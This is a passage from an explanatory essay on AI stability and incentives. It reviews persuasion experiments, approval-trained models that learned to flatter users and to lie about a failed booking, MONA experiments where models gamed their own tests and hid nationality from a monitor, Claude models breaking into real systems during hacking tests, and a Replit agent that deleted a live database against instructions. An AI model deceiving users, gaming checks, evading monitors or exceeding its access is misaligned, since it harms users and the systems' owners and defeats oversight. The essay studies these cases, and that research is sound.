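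A system can also be stable in the control theorist's sense while a reader's tastes are unstable in Farquhar and colleagues' sense. In the simulated news service, a recommender that always shows crime stories raises the reader's interest in crime at every step. Let *V* be 1 minus that interest. *V* is positive until the reader cares only about crime, and it falls with every article. It is therefore a Lyapunov function, and it proves that the reader's interests will move steadily towards crime alone. A proof that protected the reader would need a function showing that the interests stay close to where they started. No such function exists for this recommender, because the interests move away.

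### Guarantees from a model of the world

The certificate for the robot arm combines equations, a statement of what the arm should do and a program that checks whether it will. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes the same combination for AI systems in general. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or a reliable upper limit on the chance that it doesn't. In the earlier formula for stability, the specification supplies *H*, the world model supplies the probability, and the verifier shows that the probability is no greater than *d*.

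This approach is attractive for stability because a proof covers situations that nobody thought to test. It can also cover every policy, in which case it doesn't matter whether the agent has found an unlisted proxy. The world model doesn't have to be complete or exact. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* says the model should include all effects relevant to the specification, in as much detail as the specification needs, and recommends that it overstate the possible effects where feasible.

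The simulated news service shows how this could work. Picture a reader's interests as an arrow of length 1 whose direction represents the mix of topics. Showing an article adds 0.003 to the arrow along one topic and then restores its length, which turns it by at most about 0.003 radians. After *n* articles, the arrow has turned by at most 0.003*n*, and the drift measure used earlier is 1 minus the cosine of that angle:

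drift ≤ 1 − cos(0.003*n*)

Over 150 articles, drift can be at most 1 − cos(0.45), or just under 0.1. If the specification requires drift to stay below 0.1, no recommender can violate it within 150 articles, whether it predicts clicks, chooses at random or tries to manipulate the reader. This proves stability with every policy in *B* and zero chance of harm.

The proof does not rely on knowing the reader's starting interests or how the recommender works, so its limit soon becomes loose. After 500 articles the limit is 0.93, but the reader who saw 500 crime stories in a row drifted by only 0.12. To prove anything useful about longer periods, designers would have to restrict the recommender or describe readers in more detail.

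The proof also depends entirely on the figure of 0.003, which is a setting in a simulator. If a single article could turn the arrow ten times as far, the guarantee would cover only 15 articles. The figure is difficult to measure in real people because it must be the largest effect that any article could have on any reader, and experiments mostly measure averages. The study of X, for example, found an average shift in opinions, but that average does not limit the effect one video might have on one person.

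Designers could choose a very cautious figure, but a model that allows for any reaction a person might have to an article would rule out every recommender that shows anything. A narrower model lets useful systems pass, but the proof may then not hold for real readers. Real people also talk to each other, get older and notice that a feed is designed to please them. A model that leaves these out may fail once the recommender has run long enough for its effects to matter.

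Defenders of the approach have two good replies. The definition in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* allows a set of world models or a probability distribution over them, so designers can require a guarantee to hold under several competing accounts of how people respond. Some uses also need only a rough model of people. An AI system that balances supply and demand on a power grid needs a good model of generators and cables, but its specification can leave out customers' political views. The approach is therefore promising for physical systems and weakest for the delicate states that motivated path-specific objectives.

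Work on the general proposal was still at the research stage in 2026. Safeguarded AI, a programme run by Britain's publicly funded Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), was still offering funding in September. ARIA's *Funded projects* page lists teams with expertise in formal verification, category theory (an abstract branch of mathematics) and fitting AI into society.

David Dalrymple, a programme director at ARIA and one of the researchers behind *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, works on safeguards for AI in critical infrastructure such as energy networks. He told The Guardian that people can't assume advanced AI systems are reliable, and that the science needed to make that assumption was "just not likely to materialise in time given the economic pressure" (reported in Mint, *‘We will be outcompeted’*, January 2026). He said the next best thing was to control these systems and limit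 the damage they do.

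## Evidence from language models, 2024 to 2026

Nobody has a safety proof for the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, the AI systems that people now use most. These models learn to write by predicting large amounts of text, and developers then train them further with rewards. Researchers have learned about their unintended effects from experiments on users, trial training runs and accidents.

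A language model can do harm because training rewarded a harmful influence on people, because that influence is a by-product of something else that training rewarded, or because the model made a mistake. Stability concerns the last two causes. Cases where training rewarded the influence show how easily people can be manipulated.

### Deliberate persuasion

In 2022, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt guessed that political beliefs are fairly stable. A direct test would follow people who use an ordinary chatbot for months and compare them with people who don't. Most experiments have instead measured deliberate persuasion, in conversations the researchers arranged.

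*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment closer to ordinary use, with 3,160 people randomly assigned to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Another used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

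The small covert effect indirectly supports the 2022 guess. A chatbot indifferent to people's views of the policy would presumably push less hard, and less consistently in one direction, than one built to change those views, so it should have moved people by less than the covert chatbot's 1 point. But the 21-point shift shows that these views were not hard to change, so the covert chatbot may have had little effect only because the topic seldom came up. The experiment also covered only one policy, and a few people could have changed their views by much more than the 1-point average.

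Language models are most persuasive when they argue openly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy, exchanged text messages with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated the policy again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people 8.3 percentage points further than a neutral chat did. The AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did.

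The AI systems' advantage seems to come from writing more. They wrote 294 words per reply, against 54 for the debaters, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human reply lengths and typing speeds, they made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive.

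This matters for stability because a system can produce many claims without trying to change anyone's beliefs. A chatbot's long answer to a question about rent control might shift the reader's view if its claims happened to lean one way. However, all the AI persuaders in these experiments were told to persuade, so the results do not show how often systems shift views unintentionally.

Most of the effect had worn off when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of talking with OpenAI's GPT-4o remained after one month.

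Opinions that drift back are fairly stable against a single push, but repeated pushes can still move them if the part of each shift that never fades adds up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each conversation moves someone 10 points and 1.5 of those never fade. If these lasting shifts add up, 20 conversations leave a lasting shift of 30 points. If each conversation only renews the effect of the one before, the lasting shift stays at 1.5 points. An experiment with one conversation per topic cannot distinguish these cases.

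Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the persuasion measured in studies has not appeared in the real world. One reason may be that people outside an experiment rarely sit through 15 minutes of argument. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into a persuasive conversation.

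### Ordinary conversations

Experiments in which the chatbot is not told to persuade come closer to testing stability. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared people who had no conversation, people who had an ordinary informational one, and people who talked with a model instructed to argue for a side. The instructed model moved people towards its side by at least as much as campaign advertisements typically do. The informational conversations had no detectable effect, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance to look for. This supports the 2022 guess more directly than the persuasion studies do, but a conversation is much less exposure than months of use.

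*AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known*, a report by the news agency UNN, describes a *Science Advances* study in which 2,500 people wrote with AI help about issues such as the death penalty and fracking. The researchers had slanted the system to the left on some issues and to the right on others. The writers' own views moved towards the system's position, and moved further than when they saw similar suggestions as static text. Warning them about the bias made no difference.

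The researchers chose that slant on purpose, but an accidental one could presumably have the same effect, and accidental slants do seem to occur. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports preliminary results from an audit by Princeton University researchers. In the last days before the American midterm elections, 160 ChatGPT users asked the same questions in their own accounts, twice with memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. With memory on, the answers leaned towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice recommended a candidate outright, and the slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised.

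The audit measured ChatGPT's answers but not users' opinions, so it cannot show whether the slant changes what users think. The covert experiment doesn't settle this either, because its chatbot argued against people's views, while ChatGPT's answers leaned towards them. The cause of the slant is also unclear. ChatGPT may adapt to what it remembers about a user, or its training may have favoured answers that users like.

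### Training on approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied the effects of training a model directly on users' approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta that behaved well in nearly all their tests because of its safety training. In each round, the model talked with simulated users, other language models predicted whether those users would give a thumbs up or down, and training made the approved kinds of reply more likely. The model learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds.

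| Simulated setting | What the model learned | Why the user approved |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on a risky choice, two turns | Leaving out the harmful consequences | The user made the choice, enjoyed it and rated later replies higher |
| Booking a ticket, two turns | Claiming that a failed booking had succeeded | The user believed the claim |
| Therapy-like talk, one turn | Encouraging harmful wishes such as drug use | The user liked the encouragement |
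| Political questions, one turn | Agreeing strongly, even with extreme views | The user liked the agreement |

Approval rewarded every one of these replies, so an incentive explains the behaviour. But the model had an incentive to change the user only in the advice and booking settings, where approval depended on what the user came to do or believe. In the therapy and political settings, the user already had the wish or the opinion, and the conversation ended after one reply. The model would therefore gain nothing if a real user then acted on the wish or became more extreme.

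Flattery can therefore do harm that a system has no incentive to cause. A path-specific objective that held a user's opinions fixed would still reward agreement with them. It would protect the user only if those opinions were stable under constant agreement. Williams and colleagues did not simulate what happened to users after the conversations, so they showed that training for approval produces this behaviour but not how the behaviour affects users.

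Stronger evidence for the role of reward came from an experiment in which only 2 per cent of the therapy users approved of harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from cues in their background and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. If training had simply damaged the model's safety habits, both groups would have received bad advice. Other causes contribute too. The model already tended to agree with users' politics before the experiment, and behaviour learned in one setting often spread to others.

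Two remedies helped less than Williams and colleagues expected. In the therapy setting, harmful behaviour hardly fell even when they drew three-quarters of the training data from standard safety datasets. They also used another model to filter out conversations with harmful replies. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the trained model from lying about the booking, but the trained model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

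A milder version occurred in ChatGPT. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered it, because its replies had become excessively flattering. The company said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, weakened the reward signal that had been limiting flattery.

### Training that ignores later rewards

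Sebastian Farquhar, who had worked on path-specific objectives, later helped develop a training method that removes one kind of incentive from language models. *MONA* ("Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval"; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward by doing something its designers would not want. It focuses on hacks that take several steps, where an early action sets up a later reward.

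Ordinary reinforcement learning scores an action by the reward it earns now plus the rewards that follow. MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's judgement, made in advance, of how useful the action will be:

Ordinary score = reward now + later rewards

MONA score = reward now + overseer's approval

One test of MONA uses a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. The designers want only one box in the hole, and the episode ends when the camera detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push both into the hole. Suppose delivering one box takes 5 steps, and blocking the camera and delivering both takes 15 (invented numbers). The total reward is 0.95 for the first route and 1.85 for the second, so an ordinary agent blocks the camera. A MONA agent loses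 0.01 for pushing a box in front of the camera and gets no approval for it, because the overseer sees no use for that step.

The MONA paper also proves that a MONA agent, when it acts, has an instrumental control incentive on the current state, reward and approval, but none on any later state or reward. An ordinary agent has one on later states and rewards too.

Two further experiments trained Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, using the same rewards for both methods. In the first, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Under ordinary training it learned to write trivial tests, so its measured score was high even though its code was poor. Under MONA its score was lower, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests.

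In the second experiment, the model summarised a loan application and then used only the summary to decide whether to approve it. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the correct answer, while cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary model learned to avoid the penalty by conveying nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more negatively for applicants of one nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, its performance fell sharply. The MONA model's performance did not fall, and it scored about as well as a model can without using nationality.

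The approval must not depend on what actually happens after the action. When Farquhar, Varma and colleagues based the approval on the decisions of a frozen copy of the loan model, the hidden signals came back. For the same reason, they are wary of another group's 2025 proposal to reduce flattery by showing raters a simulated outcome of a reply before they judge it.

MONA does not prevent hacks that take a single step. Telling users what they want to hear earns approval immediately, so Farquhar, Varma and colleagues state that the method cannot solve this problem. The agent also still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action. MONA only removes a reason to learn multi-step hacks, so a model may still show ones it picked up elsewhere. The researchers expected the method to reduce performance somewhat and did not recommend it for the systems of 2025.

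The overseer's approval gives some protection that indifference alone does not, because an overseer who foresees damage can give an action a lower rating. The rest of the protection depends on stability, because an overseer who judges replies one at a time may approve every step of a slow drift like the one in the simulated news service.

### Agents that take real systems for a simulation

Language models increasingly act as agents that run programs and use other computers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during tests of their hacking skills. Each test was a fictional exercise in which the model had to find a piece of secret information. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open.

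In July, Anthropic thought the models had attacked real systems because they mistook those systems for part of the exercise. By September it had concluded that this explanation was too simple. It now describes the models' reasoning as biased, because they discounted evidence that would have required them to stop, and their conduct as reckless. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases and no goal beyond the assigned task.

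The three models that Anthropic studied in depth went wrong in different ways. Claude Mythos 5 kept describing the internet as simulated. In its written reasoning during the incident, it clearly judged about 1 per cent of the pieces of evidence to come from real systems. When Anthropic showed each piece by itself to separate copies of the model, they judged 79 per cent to come from real systems. An internal research model checked whether the internet was real, wrongly decided that it was a replica, and stopped when it noticed the mistake. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it.

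The models chose to break in, so their actions were deliberate in the everyday sense. In Farquhar, Carey and Everitt's narrow sense, which depends on incentives, the access was deliberate but the harm was not. As the models understood their task, access to the outside systems was a step towards the secret. Harming the owners contributed nothing, so by the test that Ward and colleagues proposed, the models did not intend the harm, just as Bob did not intend to destroy Alice's car.

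Anthropic's reruns of the Mythos 5 incident are consistent with this. When researchers inserted a line stating unambiguously that the target was on the public internet, the model always abandoned its original plan, though in 22 per cent of the reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A model that aimed to hurt outsiders would have had no reason to stop. Weaker evidence that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed its actions.

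Calling the harm non-deliberate does not excuse it, since people are generally responsible for risks they knowingly take, and several of these risks were visible. The classification matters because it affects what the outside systems would have to withstand. An agent that regards deleting a project as a step in its task will type the confirmation phrase, so the system has to be secure as well as safe. If natural behaviour includes reckless pursuit of an assigned task, then much of what counts as stable under random or careless use is unstable.

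The incidents also resemble the mace-selling agent from 2021, which relied on a wrong model of its world. When an outside system had nothing to do with the exercise, breaking into it could not yield the secret. A correct causal diagram would have no path from that system to success, so an analyst would find no incentive to break in. The path existed only in the language model's representation of its situation. Removing incentives from the true diagram is therefore not enough when an agent can misjudge where it is.

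It is unclear how far training produced the recklessness. Anthropic found mild biased reasoning in roughly 2 to 4 per cent of the training episodes it checked. The rate did not rise during training, although one would expect it to if training rewarded such reasoning. However, Anthropic also simulated a different attack, based on an incident that another company had disclosed. Eight Claude models never carried it out, while a variant that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in its rewards did so in 38 per cent of runs. This suggests that rewarding a model for exploiting such flaws can lead it to cause harm in other settings, even where the harm is not rewarded.

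### A deleted database

Agents also destroy things by mistake. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from the company Replit had deleted his project's live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives and companies. He had told it to make no further changes. The agent told him that he could not recover the data, but he restored it.

Nothing in Lemkin's account suggests that the deletion helped the agent with its task, so removing an incentive would not have prevented it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones. This change makes the live data stable by isolating it from whatever the agent does during development. Previously, the agent could reach the live database, and protecting it depended on the agent obeying Lemkin's instruction.

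Instructions can also become less effective as an agent works. In Anthropic's reruns, Mythos 5 stopped 90 per cent of the time when the last thing it had read was a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task. Three turns after the reminder, it stopped 40 per cent of the time.

### Consistent and inconsistent failures

Since random choice counts as natural behaviour, it matters how much of a model's failure is random. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ran models at least 30 times on most questions and split their errors into two parts:

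error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of the error that recurs on every attempt, and variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. The main measure, called error-incoherence, is variance as a share of total error.

In a hypothetical example, two agents write code that has to pass four automatic tests, and each fails one test per attempt. The first always fails the same test, and the second fails one at random. The error is the average squared distance from a perfect score on each test.

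| Agent | Error | Bias² | Variance | Inconsistent share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails the same test | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0% |
| Fails a random test | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 75% |

The researchers applied this to science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about safety, using Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the inconsistent share of its errors. Difficulty alone doesn't explain this, because when they divided attempts at the same question into longer and shorter halves, the two halves were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer half were less consistent.

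The effect of capability depended on the task. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions but less consistent errors on the hardest questions, although the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models of various sizes to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Bias fell much faster than variance as model size increased, which suggests that the models learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to keep to it over many steps.

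Hägele and colleagues infer that the failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will often look like industrial accidents, and less often like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, stability will matter more, because a stable state withstands accidents. However, their tasks had clear right answers, and they believe the training goals in those tasks matched what the designers wanted. They expect bias to dominate where the goal is badly specified, as it was for the models that learned to flatter users because users approved of flattery.

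Inconsistency is also an imperfect sign that harm is unmotivated. A recommender that narrows every reader's tastes does so consistently, although it has no incentive to. The inconsistent share of the error can also rise just because failures become rarer. If an agent does harm in a fraction *p* of identical runs, the error is *p*, the bias term is *p*² and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so the inconsistent share is 1 − *p*. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs and two newer models did so in about 30 per cent. If the runs are treated as identical, the inconsistent share is about 20 per cent for Mythos 5 and 70 per cent for the newer models, even though the newer models may only be doing the same thing less often. The comparison of long and short attempts avoids this problem, because their accuracy was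 about equal.

Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced the variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers. This works for exam questions, but an agent usually cannot take an action, such as deleting a live database, ten times and keep the average.

Inconsistent failures are also harder to find in advance, because a rare one takes many runs to catch. The long tasks, where inconsistent failures made up the largest share of failures, are the most expensive to repeat.
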